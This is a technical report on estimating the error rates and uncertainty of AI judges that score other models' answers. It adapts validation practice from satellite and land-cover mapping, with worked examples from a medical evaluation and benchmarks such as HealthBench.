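1. Start with the majority verdict on each answer as a provisional label.
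2. Use these labels to estimate each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of right answers.
3. Use those estimates to calculate the probability that each answer is right, giving more weight to better judges.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these probabilities until the figures stop changing.

Estimating error rates from a single set of answers requires at least three judges. Three pass-or-fail verdicts can combine in eight ways, and the shares of those combinations add up to 100%, so they provide seven independent numbers. The model has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of right answers. This leaves no numbers to test the model, so it can fit the data perfectly even if the judges share errors. Four judges provide 15 numbers for nine unknowns, so some kinds of shared error will show up as a poor fit.

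S. L. Hui and S. D. Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without trusted labels if both are applied to two groups with different rates of disease. Similarly, two judges scoring an easy and a hard set of answers provide six numbers for six unknowns. If judge A's pass rate falls by 18 points from the easy set to the hard one and judge B's falls by 9, judge A's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) must be twice judge B's. The method requires each judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets, but *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns that these rates can depend on the material a judge reads.

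Conditional independence is the weakest assumption when the judges are models. Suppose half of the answers are right and nine judges are each 80% accurate. If their errors are independent, the odds that a unanimous pass is correct are about 260,000 to 1. Kohli's nine judges carried roughly as much information as 2.2 independent ones, which would reduce the odds to about 21 to 1, so a statistical model that assumes independence would greatly overstate them.

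*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that counting votes gives the same result for a panel that is unanimously right and one that is unanimously wrong. The Dawid–Skene model does not solve this problem, because it also uses only the verdicts.

Graded scores are also harder to handle because a judge with K possible grades has K(K − 1) unknown error rates, which is two for pass or fail but 20 for a five-point scale. The Dawid–Skene model assumes that answers fall into distinct classes. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if quality is continuous, the model's estimates have an error that does not shrink as the number of items grows.

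### Ranking systems without correct labels

Ranking the systems under test is sometimes easier than measuring the judges' errors. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when the systems can be ranked without any correct labels.

With pass-or-fail verdicts, one judge is enough to rank systems correctly if it is better than chance and has the same error rates for every system. Its pass rate then rises with true accuracy, so the ranking is correct even though the scores are not. If judges may treat their own answers differently, ranking requires at least two judges and four systems. The judges' errors don't have to be independent, because the method compares pass rates rather than agreement between judges.

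Constant error rates are still a hard condition to meet. The judges in Fiedler's biology test did not have constant error rates, and they ranked the weaker system above the stronger one.

With three or more grades, even constant error rates are not enough. Suppose a judge gives two systems these marks:

| | Low (1) | Middle (2) | High (3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 10% | 70% | 20% | 2.10 |
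| System B | 25% | 45% | 30% | 2.05 |

If the judge marks accurately, A is better. But the judge may give a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 3. In that case, 40% of A's answers and 60% of B's deserve a 3, and B is better, with a true average of 2.35 against A's 2.30. Having the same judge mark more answers would not show whether A or B is better.

Vossler and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian model. The evaluator states how the judge's error rates might vary, then checks how much the ranking depends on those assumptions. This shows the uncertainty but cannot remove it.

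### Allowing for some shared errors

Evaluators can relax the independence assumption only if they add other information. In the simplest case, they already know the size of the shared error. Zwieback and colleagues show how to adjust the triple collocation formulas for a known covariance between two data sets.

With a fourth data set, an evaluator can estimate an unknown covariance between errors, as in the soil-moisture study. In the example with X, Y and Z, suppose a fourth source, W, has errors unrelated to those of the others. The evaluator can then use X, Z and W to estimate X's error, which gives the correct value of 1, and Y, Z and W to estimate Y's, which gives 2. The covariance of X and Y is 5, but it would be 4 if they shared no errors, so the covariance of their errors is 1.

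The evaluator has to know which pair shares errors, though. Suppose Z and W share errors with a covariance of 1, but the evaluator assumes that X and Y do. This wrong assumption fits the data perfectly, but the estimates for X and Y become 1.8 and 2.8, and the method reports an error covariance of 0.8 between them that does not exist.

Adding data sets helps, but Zwieback and colleagues proved that part of the error structure stays hidden however many are used. Five perfect sensors would all give the same reading, but so would five sensors with identical errors, and the readings alone can't distinguish the two cases.

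*Error Correcting Algorithms for Sparsely Correlated Regressors* (2019) applies similar algebra to machine-learning models that predict numbers, and allows for correlated errors between a few of them. The method might suit a panel with one or two related models, but it suits Kohli's panel less well because those judges also shared errors across model families.

Some methods address a particular kind of shared error:

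- *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models repeated verdicts from one judge without treating the repeats as independent. It needs no correct labels if the judge accepts right items much more often than wrong ones. In exchange, it depends more heavily on the statistical model being correct than methods that use a random sample of trusted labels.
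- Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, adjust for judges that are unusually generous or strict in particular languages. They need scores from every judge in every language and have to assume that the differences are bias, not skill. On a test with seven languages and five judges, agreement with human preferences rose from 68.7% to 76.6%. But if all the judges marked Swahili five points too low, the adjustment would leave that error in place.

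Another option is to assume less and accept a less precise answer. *Nonparametric triple collocation* drops the assumption that each measurement is the truth plus an error. Without that assumption, the data don't determine a single answer, so it reports bounds.

### Planting known errors

Evaluators can also create test items whose correct labels they know. In satellite simulation experiments, researchers start with an invented landscape or a model's output and treat it as the truth. They calculate what the satellite would record, add instrument noise, and run the usual algorithm on the result. They can then compare the algorithm's estimate with the truth at every point.

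Such a test can show how noise, cloud or gaps in coverage affect a product, but it is weaker evidence that the algorithm's physics is right. If the simulation and the algorithm use the same equations for how radar waves pass through a forest, any mistake in those equations cancels out and the algorithm looks more accurate than it is.

The equivalent for AI judges is to damage good answers deliberately. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had language models do this in a controlled way to translations, summaries and answers to questions. They ranked automatic evaluation metrics using the damaged texts instead of human ratings, then compared this ranking with one based on human ratings. The two rankings had a correlation above 0.9 for question answering in several languages.

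This is good evidence that planted errors can help choose between metrics, but it does not show that a metric catches planted and natural errors equally often. Suppose an evaluator changes one fact in each of 200 medical answers that clinicians have approved, and the judge rejects 180 of the altered answers. Its specificity is 90% on these planted errors, but it was only 60% on the system's own errors in the earlier example. Using 90% in the Rogan–Gladen correction would raise the judge's score from 70% to 75%, although the true accuracy is 60%.

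Planted errors are more useful for finding particular weaknesses, including those that all the judges share. A pharmacist could list 40 recommended doses that have changed recently and write two versions of an answer for each, one with the old dose and one with the new. If every judge passes 25 of the outdated versions, the evaluator has found a shared error that comparing the judges would not have revealed. A language model might not have planted that error, because it may also treat the old dose as correct.

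### Using these methods with a panel of language models

The methods need different conditions and answer different questions.

| Method | Main condition | What it can establish for a panel |
|---|---|---|
| Triple collocation | Numerical scores with independent errors | The size of each judge's random error, but not its leniency |
| Categorical triple collocation | Conditionally independent errors | Which judge has the highest J |
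| Latent class model | Conditionally independent errors, with most judges better than chance | Each judge's sensitivity and specificity, and the share of right answers |
| Comparing pass rates | A judge with the same error rates for every system | The order of the systems, but not their accuracy |
| Planted errors | Certainty about the original answers and the changes | Which of the planted errors each judge misses |

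An evaluator with a trusted sample can check conditional independence directly. Suppose clinicians have identified 160 wrong answers, of which judge A passes 40% and judge B passes 30%. If the judges' errors were independent, about 19 of the answers (12%) would pass both. If 35 pass both, the judges share errors, and a latent class model that ignores this will probably overestimate their accuracy. The evaluator should make the same comparison for the right answers.

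By then, the trusted sample has already provided the judges' sensitivity and specificity, so the latent class model adds little for that system. It is more useful when nobody can supply trusted labels, for example in a language that none of the available clinicians speak. In that case, the evaluator should repeat the calculation with several plausible amounts of shared error and report the range of results. Planted errors can show which mistakes the judges share, but not how often those mistakes occur in real answers.

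## Carrying uncertainty through to the reported result

The medical system's corrected score was 60%, with a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. The standard error accounts only for random variation in which answers the clinicians and the judge marked. Other clinicians might have accepted 57% of the same answers, and a reworded prompt might have changed some of the judge's verdicts. A reader who sees an interval of 56 to 64% will probably assume it covers these possibilities too.

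### Combining uncertainties

Laboratories in many fields follow the same rules for combining uncertainties, JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008). JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, and most people know the document by its subtitle, the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement, or GUM. In outline, the method is as follows:

1. Write down how the result follows from its inputs, and list everything that could be wrong with them. Correct any bias of known size.
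2. Give each remaining source a standard uncertainty, which is the standard deviation of the values it could reasonably take. This can come from repeated measurements, or from other evidence such as a calibration certificate or an expert's judgement.
3. Work out how much the result changes when each input changes by one unit.
4. Combine the contributions, allowing for correlations between them.
5. Multiply the total by a coverage factor, k, to get an interval. For normally distributed errors, k = 2 gives about 95% confidence.

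For a result with two inputs, step 4 uses this formula:

u² = a²u₁² + b²u₂² + 2ab × r × u₁u₂

Here u₁ and u₂ are the standard uncertainties of the inputs, a and b are the effects from step 3, and r is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are unrelated, r is zero and only the squared terms remain. The largest source then accounts for most of the combined uncertainty, so uncertainties of 3 and 1 combine to about 3.2.

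Correlation between errors can increase or decrease the uncertainty of a result, depending on how the scores are combined. Suppose two scores each have an uncertainty of 3 points. If their errors are independent, the average of the scores has an uncertainty of 2.1 points and the difference has an uncertainty of 4.2. If both scores contain exactly the same error, the uncertainty of the average stays at 3, but the error cancels in the difference.

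### Testing whether two results agree

Once two results have stated uncertainties, a simple test shows whether they are compatible. Loew and colleagues give the version that satellite scientists use:

|x − y| < k × √(u_x² + u_y² + s²)

The two results are x and y, with uncertainties u_x and u_y. The extra term s covers mismatch, which is the difference expected because the two measurements do not describe exactly the same place and time.

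Suppose a satellite map gives 250 tonnes of biomass per hectare for a pixel, with an uncertainty of 20, and field plots inside the pixel give 310, with an uncertainty of 15. Without a mismatch term, the limit for k = 2 is 50 tonnes, so the difference of 60 looks like an error in one of the two. But the plots cover only part of the pixel. If this partial coverage adds an uncertainty of 25 tonnes, the limit rises to about 71 and the two estimates are consistent.

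A product can pass the test easily when the uncertainties are large, so passing does not show that it is accurate enough to use. The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent. If the map and the plots rely on the same allometric equation, an error in that equation shifts both estimates in the same direction, and the test cannot detect it.

### From weighed trees to a satellite map

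The draft biomass protocol by Duncanson and colleagues lists thirteen sources of error between the weighed trees and a regional total. Some of these sources occur twice when an airborne lidar map links the field plots to the satellite product, because researchers fit one model to predict biomass from lidar and another to predict it from satellite data. The table lists the main sources in this case and how averaging the map over a large area affects each.

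| Link | Source of error | Effect of averaging over a large area |
|---|---|---|
| Weighed trees | One moisture factor, from a few samples, converts every tree's fresh weight to dry weight | Remains |
| Allometric equation | Its coefficients come from a limited number of trees | Remains |
| Allometric equation | Researchers could have chosen another published equation | Remains |
| Allometric equation | Trees of the same diameter differ in mass | Averages out |
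| Field plots | Random errors in stem diameter, typically 3 to 7% | Averages out |
| Field plots | One value of wood density serves for many trees | Remains for those trees |
| Field plots | Chance in where the plots fell | Shrinks only with more plots |
| Airborne lidar map | Coefficients of the model from lidar to biomass | Remains wherever the model applies |
| Satellite product | Coefficients of the model from satellite data to biomass | Remains |
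| Both maps | Single pixels scatter around the model's prediction | Averages out, but slowly if neighbouring pixels err alike |

Errors shared by many trees or pixels do not average out. Suppose each plot has 400 trees of similar size, and the equation is typically 30% out for a single tree. If these errors are independent, the total is only 1.5% out for one plot and 0.15% out for 100 plots. But all the trees share the errors in the moisture factor and the equation's coefficients. If these uncertainties are 4% and 6%, they contribute 7.2% when combined in quadrature, whether the total covers one tree or 40,000.

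Suppose also that biomass varies by 40% from plot to plot. With 100 plots, sampling adds 4% uncertainty to the regional average, bringing the total to about 8.2%. A mapmaker who treats the plot values as exact will report only the 4%, about half the real uncertainty. With 1,000 plots, the real uncertainty falls only to 7.3%, but the mapmaker will report 1.3%, less than a fifth of it.

According to the protocol, researchers often find that errors from the allometric equation are negligible compared with sampling variability. This is plausible when there are few plots. In the example, 10 plots would give a sampling uncertainty of about 13%, well above the 7.2% from the shared errors. The finding does not justify leaving out the equation's errors in a survey with thousands of plots.

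Random errors in measuring diameters can also become a bias in the next step of the chain, because they can flatten the slope of an equation fitted to those diameters. Studies cited in the protocol found that the choice of equation can be a significant source of error, and it may be one reason why the two pantropical maps differ. In their 2019 review, Duncanson and colleagues add that many equations developed in closed forest do not suit the same species growing in the open. Carrying such an equation's stated uncertainty forward will not reveal the bias from using it on open-grown trees.

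### Simulating the whole chain

With this many links, the formulas become unwieldy, so the protocol recommends Monte Carlo simulation. JCGM (2023), an introduction to the GUM, lists a method of this kind, called propagation of distributions, alongside the formula-based one. For biomass, a run goes roughly like this:

1. Draw one moisture factor and one set of equation coefficients from their likely ranges, and use them for every tree that depends on them.
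2. Draw a separate random error for each tree, then add up the trees in each plot.
3. Fit the map model to these plot values, and draw its coefficients and pixel errors in the same way.
4. Calculate the regional average and its sampling variance.

After many runs, the total variance is approximately the average sampling variance plus the variance of the regional averages between runs. The protocol calls this hybrid inference because it combines the uncertainty from random sampling with that from the models that produced the sample's values. It recommends this approach for biomass in general because ordinary sampling formulas assume the reference values have negligible error.

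An analyst can easily get the first step wrong by drawing a new moisture factor for each tree. This treats an error shared by all the trees as thousands of independent errors, which average out in the simulation.

The 2020 draft miscalculates the uncertainty of single pixels. It divides the variance between runs by the number of runs, so every pixel looks more certain as more runs are added. This calculation gives the precision of the simulated average, but a pixel's uncertainty is the spread between runs.

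The protocol also allows for missing information. If an equation's developers published only its coefficients, the mapmaker has "little choice" but to treat the other errors as negligible. The reported uncertainty is then likely to be too low, and readers can account for this only if the mapmaker names the sources of error left out.

### Variation among interpreters

Land-cover maps have a shorter chain, but the people who label the reference points disagree. Stehman, Mousoupetros and colleagues (2022), in *Incorporating interpreter variability into estimation of the total variance*, measured how much this disagreement adds to the total variance. Seven analysts each labelled the same 300 pixels in the US Pacific Northwest. The researchers estimated the area of five classes from the labels of each of the 21 possible pairs of analysts.

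On average, differences between interpreters made up 25% of the total variance for cropland and 76% for grass and shrub. The usual variance formula, which treats each label as correct, underestimated the variance by 3% for cropland and 33% for grass and shrub. The resulting standard errors were about 2% and 18% too low.

The understatement is smaller than the interpreters' share, probably because the usual formula already captures part of their variation. An interpreter's occasional mistakes add scatter to the labels, which the formula includes. It misses consistent habits, such as labeling every doubtful pixel as shrub, which shift many labels in the same direction.

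The method needs only two independent interpretations of a random part of the sample, so an evaluator could use it for clinicians' marks too. It is less reliable than the 2022 study's averages suggest, because those cover 21 pairs of analysts and an assessment with a single pair gets one noisy result. Wickham, Stehman and colleagues (2026), in *Thematic accuracy assessment of the National Land Cover Database (NLCD2021)*, applied the method to the official US land-cover map, adding variation among interpreters to the sampling variance of the area estimates. The total was often smaller than the usual variance estimate, although it was supposed to include an additional source of error. They suspect that the estimator is highly unstable and call for more work before people rely on it.

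The same assessment shows how much measured accuracy can depend on the definition of agreement. With 16 classes, the map was 73% accurate (standard error 1 point) when only the interpreter's main label counted, and 89% accurate (standard error 0.7 points) when the alternative label counted as well. That 16-point gap is far larger than the sampling error, so the report has to state which rule it used.

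### An error budget for the medical score

The same method works for the medical evaluation. The table lists three sources, in percentage points.

| Source | Standard uncertainty | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and correction | 2.1 | Calculated from 400 trusted answers and 2,000 other verdicts |
| The judge's prompt and reruns | 1.0 | Assumed |
| Differences between expert panels | 3.0 | Assumed |

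If the three uncertainties are independent, their total is √(2.1² + 1.0² + 3.0²), or 3.8 points. With a coverage factor of k = 2, the result is 60% with an interval of about 52 to 68%, nearly twice as wide as the interval from sampling alone.

The uncertainty budget should include the panel term if "right" means acceptable to clinicians in general who follow the agreed procedure. The term can be omitted if the report claims only that these particular clinicians accepted about 60% of the answers, but few readers will be interested in that narrower claim.

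The next table shows what the evaluator could gain by putting more resources into different parts of the evaluation. It assumes that the panels vary independently.

| Design | Sampling and correction | Prompt and reruns | Panels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 20,000 judge-only answers instead of 2,000 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 800 trusted answers instead of 400 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
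| Four panels, each marking 100 of the 400 answers | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Using ten times as many judge-labelled answers reduces the sampling term only from 2.14 to 2.08 points, and the total does not visibly change. Doubling the clinicians' work reduces the total slightly. Sharing the original 400 answers among four panels reduces it most and requires no extra marks, although recruiting four panels takes more effort. Some answers should go to more than one panel, so that the evaluator can replace the assumed 3.0 with a measured value.

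The budget also changes how the evaluator should read a conflicting result. Suppose a second hospital has its own panel mark 400 random answers from the same system, to questions from the same source, and the panel accepts 68%. If the evaluator counts only sampling errors, the largest difference consistent with them at k = 2 is about 6 points, so the results seem to conflict because they differ by 8. If the second panel, like the first, has an uncertainty of 3 points, including both panels' uncertainties raises the limit to nearly 11 points, and the two results are consistent.

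A comparison between two systems is more precise if the same panel marks both. A strict panel lowers both scores, so most of its effect cancels in the difference. If the effect cancels completely and the other errors are independent, the difference between two systems with uncertainty budgets like this one has an uncertainty of about 3.3 points instead of 5.4. Some of the effect will remain if the panel's members particularly dislike one system's style.

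### How much judges, prompts and reruns add

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) estimated a similar budget from data. One test used 141 responses from four AI systems to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Three judges scored the responses repeatedly, with several wordings of their instructions, and a statistical model divided the variance of the average score into components.

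Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the wording. Differences between the responses themselves accounted for 20.8%. Wording on its own and random variation between reruns each added less than 0.5%.

The obvious remedy is therefore to add judges. Using three judges and three wordings would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one wording. Keeping three judges but using five wordings and eight reruns would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of one judge and one wording.

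In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the full ones, so the real uncertainty was roughly two to three times what an evaluator would have reported. The problem gets worse as the sample grows, as it did with the forest plots. In a simulation on data from Chatbot Arena, nominal 95% intervals from one judge and one wording had reasonable coverage with 100 comparisons, but contained the target only 78% of the time with 2,000. The target was the average over all the judges and wordings in the study, so even the better intervals don't account for errors that all the judges share.

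*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect. Five models answered the MT-Bench questions and judged one another. With a single judge, differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance in a system's average score. Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself 8.0 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave it 6.0. Three models came first, depending on the judge.

Much of the variance in a single system's score comes from how strict the judge is in general, which would cancel in a ranking, but the part that differs between systems remains and can change which system ranks first. When one randomly chosen judge marked five answers to each question, the top model differed from the whole panel's choice in 51% of repeated draws.

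Zhu and colleagues propose rotating judges across the answers so that each marks an equal share. This costs no more than using one judge, and it cut the rate of wrong winners to 20%. On MindEval, a test of mental-health support, rankings were already much more stable, and every method that used several judges eliminated changes at the top of the ranking. As in Messing's study, results were compared with the panel's average.

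These studies concern uncorrected scores. The medical budget includes only 1.0 point for the judge's prompt and reruns because its score is corrected using the trusted sample. This corrects for the judge's average strictness, whatever the prompt's wording, as long as the judge marks both sets of answers with the same model and prompt. The 1.0 is a cautious allowance, and leaving it out would lower the total only to 3.7. For a score without a trusted sample, the judge would probably be the largest entry in the budget.

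Several other evaluations report how much their scores vary:

- In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini graded 200 items per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, similar to typical gaps between neighbouring models. The benchmark's developers recommend reading its rankings as broad tiers.
- *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) compared rerunning its three judges with collecting new answers from the systems. New answers added more variance for all three systems tested (0.25 to 0.45, against at most 0.18 for the judges). With only three sets of answers per system, these figures are rough.
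- *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had three strong models from different families grade the same answers to HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and found that the results varied with the grader. The researchers knew of no earlier systematic study of this for HealthBench.

The share of variance attributed to prompt wording depends on which prompts the evaluator considers equivalent. Messing also tested models on MMLU, which has an answer key and needs no judge. Across four wordings of the instructions, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3%, and wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off before they gave an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%. Messing excluded that version because it changed the task, which seems right.

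### How much physicians add

The largest entry in the medical budget, 3.0 points for differences between panels, was an assumption. Figures from Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, help to check it. They analysed 60,896 marks by 186 physicians. Each mark recorded whether an AI answer met a criterion. Most cases had two marks, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

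Some physicians were stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variance in the marks, which corresponds to a standard deviation between physicians of about 6.6 percentage points. If groups of five randomly chosen physicians shared the marking equally, the standard deviation of average strictness between groups would be 6.6/√5, or 2.9 points. An allowance of 3.0 points is therefore reasonable for a panel of about five, and it should be 4.6 for a panel of two. The HealthBench physicians worked on the same project, so panels from different hospitals or countries may differ more.

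The criterion explained another 15.8% of the variance, leaving 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this remainder to physicians reacting differently to particular cases. But their model had no separate term for the case, so the remainder also includes real differences in quality between answers. The disagreement rate suggests that differences between physicians marking the same case account for about 60% of the total variance. These differences mostly average out over hundreds of answers, and the sampling term already includes their random part.

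Some disagreement is avoidable. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the question was ambiguous or lacked context as when there was no uncertainty, but they were no higher when the medical knowledge itself was uncertain. Adding the missing details to the questions should therefore reduce disagreement, but only modestly, because this factor explained about 3% of the variation.

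### Errors without an accepted estimate

Every uncertainty budget depends on which questions the score is supposed to cover. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. Accuracy on the wider set has a wider interval because the benchmark could have included other questions from it. Two systems can therefore differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider set.

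Some published intervals account for even less of the uncertainty. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents on command-line tasks, bases its intervals on repeated attempts at the same 89 tasks. Those intervals separate 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing recalculated the intervals to allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, they overlapped for all 16 pairs. The published order is therefore much less certain than it looks, although overlapping intervals do not prove that two models are equal.

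Even the wider set in NIST's definition consists of questions similar to those in the benchmark. There is no accepted way to calculate how far the questions in that set differ from what people ask in real use. Messing's method also leaves out this difference. In the paper's example, a toxicity test that contains no coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete estimates.

An evaluator can at least try plausible cases. Suppose a fifth of real medical questions concern children, the test contained none, and the system's accuracy on them could be anywhere from 30 to 90%. If it is 60% accurate on the rest, its overall accuracy lies between 54 and 66%. The GUM allows an evaluator to convert this range into a standard uncertainty. If every value in the range is equally likely, the standard uncertainty is 6/√3, or about 3.5 points, which raises the medical total from 3.8 to about 5. But the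 one-fifth share and the 30 to 90% range are both guesses, so it is clearer to report the 54 to 66% range separately than to include it in the total.

Comparing expert panels also does not reveal a mistake that all the experts make, and Messing's budget has no term for a judge that treats one system differently from another.

For the medical system, the evaluator could report an accuracy of 60% on questions like those in the test, with a standard uncertainty of 3.8 points. This includes an assumed 3.0 points for differences between panels. The report should add that the uncertainty does not cover kinds of question missing from the test or mistakes common to all clinicians.

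## Grading the validation and repeating it after changes

The medical system's score of 60%, with an uncertainty of 3.8 points, holds for one version of the system, one version of the judge and one kind of question. Someone reading it a year later will want to know how thoroughly the evaluator checked the judge and whether the result still applies. The CEOS scale of validation stages covers both points for satellite products.

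### The five validation stages

The scale began with three stages. Morisette, Baret and Liang (2006) explained in *Special Issue on Global Land Product Validation* that the question of whether a product is validated rarely has a strict yes or no answer, and that checking a global product takes a lot of money and effort. Stage 1 required a small number of independent measurements from selected places and times. Stage 2 required a widely distributed set, and stage 3 required independent measurements that were systematic, statistically robust and representative of global conditions.

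CEOS has since added a stage at each end and more conditions in between.

| Stage | Evidence required | Variables at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None. The product counts as a beta version | None listed |
| 1 | Comparison with reference data for a small set of places and times, typically fewer than 30 | Snow, fire radiative power |
| 2 | Comparison for a larger set, typically more than 30, plus checks of consistency over space and time and with similar products. Results appear in a peer-reviewed journal | Biomass, evapotranspiration, seasonal plant growth, sunlight absorbed by plants |
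| 3 | As stage 2, but with well-quantified uncertainties, places and times that represent global conditions, and procedures that follow agreed good practice | Leaf area, land surface temperature, active fires, burned area, vegetation indices |
| 4 | As stage 3, with updated results for each new version or as the time series grows, and with fiducial reference measurements where appropriate and available | Land cover, albedo (how much sunlight the surface reflects), soil moisture |

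The current definitions of stages 1 and 3 are looser in one respect than those of 2006, which called for independent measurements. They now allow "in situ or other suitable reference data", so a modelled reference can count towards a stage if reviewers consider it suitable. Users therefore still need to look up what the reference was.

The definitions also leave room for interpretation. Tyukavina and colleagues note that "globally representative" has no standard meaning, so for land cover they ask for a probability sample at stage 2 and above. In their reading, a map stays at stage 2 if its makers did part of the validation improperly or described their methods too briefly. To reach stage 3, the makers must follow good practice and publish standard errors for the overall accuracy and for each class, but they don't have to estimate the uncertainty of every pixel.

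### What a stage does and does not mean

A stage describes the evidence about a product's accuracy, not the accuracy itself. A map that is 60% accurate can reach stage 3 if its makers measured that figure properly. A map that nobody has checked is at stage 0, however accurate it is.

CEOS lists each variable at the highest validation stage that any of its products has reached. Land cover is at stage 4 because a few programmes, such as the European Copernicus service, have updated their validation along with their maps. Tyukavina and colleagues say that this is not yet common, mainly because few programmes have budgeted for it. Many other global land-cover maps are still released without rigorous independent validation. To help users find validated maps, the land-cover group keeps a list of those that have reached at least stage 2. Its leaders check each new candidate and may leave out a map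 with a flawed sampling design or poorly described methods.

A product does not have to pass through the stages in order. The land-cover protocol advises makers of new maps to aim directly for stage 3, and for stage 4 if they plan to update the map.

Accuracy also varies from place to place, so a good global validation may be a poor guide to accuracy in any one country. The protocol encourages users to assess accuracy themselves in the region they care about.

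### A version for AI evaluations

The scale below adapts the CEOS stages to evaluations that use a model as judge. It is this report's proposal and has no official standing.

| Stage | Evidence about the judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | No comparison with experts or another trusted reference. Agreement with other models does not count |
| 1 | Comparison with trusted labels for a few answers, or for answers that do not represent the test |
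| 2 | Comparison on a representative sample that includes at least 50 right and 50 wrong answers. Two or more experts marked them without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the evaluator published the method and the counts |
| 3 | As stage 2, but with separate error rates for each system under test, a corrected score, and an uncertainty that includes differences between experts |
| 4 | As stage 3, repeated whenever the judge, the systems, the questions or the correct answers change |

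The minimum of 50 answers of each kind follows the mapmakers' rule of thumb for classes. It replaces the CEOS threshold of 30 locations, and publishing the counts replaces peer review.

Stage 3 requires separate error rates because AI evaluators often check a judge once and then use it on dozens of systems. CEOS does not need this rule because mapmakers compare each map directly with the reference. The medical evaluation would reach stage 3 if the evaluator measured the differences between expert panels instead of assuming they were 3.0 points.

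Evidence at stage 1 can reveal a problem but rarely its size. *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026) describes an open process for training medical models, partly on model-written questions and answers. A clinician audited 60 items from an early version of the data and rejected a sixth of them. Two AI judges that also checked the data found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations. Finding four out of ten is clearly poor, but with so few cases, the judges' true detection rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74%.

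### Grading three medical evaluations

Two of the evaluations come from *MeditronFO*. One, AutoMOOVE, automates a platform on which clinicians write tricky patient cases and compare two models' answers. Model judges compare the answers in place of the clinicians, seeing each pair in both orders, and the result counts as a tie if a judge's choice changes with the order.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked the judges against 576 comparisons by clinicians who did not know which models had written the answers. The best judge, Gemma-4-31B, had a kappa of 0.58, or 0.72 without ties. The number of comparisons and the blinding would suit stage 2. However, the researchers kept only the pairs on which every clinician agreed. This is understandable, because the other pairs have no agreed answer, but it leaves out cases that a judge would probably also find hard. The clinicians had also compared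 answers from existing models, whereas the judges went on to score answers from new models. AutoMOOVE is therefore at stage 1.

The same team also ran HealthBench, a benchmark in which a model grades medical answers against criteria written by physicians. They again used Gemma-4-31B as the grader, and checked it by comparing its results with the scores OpenAI had reported for one model. Both sets of scores came from model graders, so this use of HealthBench is at stage 0, even though physicians wrote the criteria. Another team could reach a higher stage with the same questions if it properly checked its grader.

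*JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, has stronger evidence. For each case, two physicians marked whether one answer met each criterion, and a further review settled their disagreements. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that had the same wording for both, with a kappa of 0.51, so readers can see how much the reference itself varies. The evaluators also set rules for the graders:

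- They exclude a grader if its verdicts on the same items agree less than 90% of the time across three runs.
- They exclude it if more than 1% of its outputs are unreadable after ten retries, or if more than 1% are cut off.
- If a grader and a system come from the same developer, they also report the system's rank under a second grader.

This is good evidence for stage 2. The marked answers come from Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, so stage 3 would require error rates for each of those three and new marks for any other system in the ranking.

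The evidence for the English graders is weaker because the evaluators could compare them with physicians on only the 52 cases that overlapped with HealthBench's published marks. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians, who scored 0.73 against each other. *JHealthBench-L* describes this check as indirect, and it amounts to stage 1. Evidence that graders are reliable in one language does not show that they are reliable in another, just as a global map's overall accuracy does not establish its accuracy in a single country.

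| Evaluation | How the evaluators checked the judge | Main gap | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench in *MeditronFO* | Against OpenAI's reported scores for one model | No expert marks for this grader | 0 |
| AutoMOOVE | Against clinicians on 576 pairs | Only pairs on which clinicians were unanimous | 1 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, in Japanese | Against two physicians per case | Marked answers from only three systems | 2 |

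### How mapmakers keep a validation current

A land-cover validation goes out of date when the mapmakers release a new map, which may have different errors, or when the land changes, making some reference labels wrong.

A sample used to validate a new map has to suit classes and boundaries that did not exist when the mapmakers drew the sample. Tyukavina and colleagues describe two designs that allow this. A US monitoring programme started with a simple random sample so that it could collect labels before the map was finished, then added points in particular classes. The Copernicus team used strata that did not depend on its own map. Mapmakers can also keep strata from an old map if they use formulas that do not assume the strata match the new map's classes.

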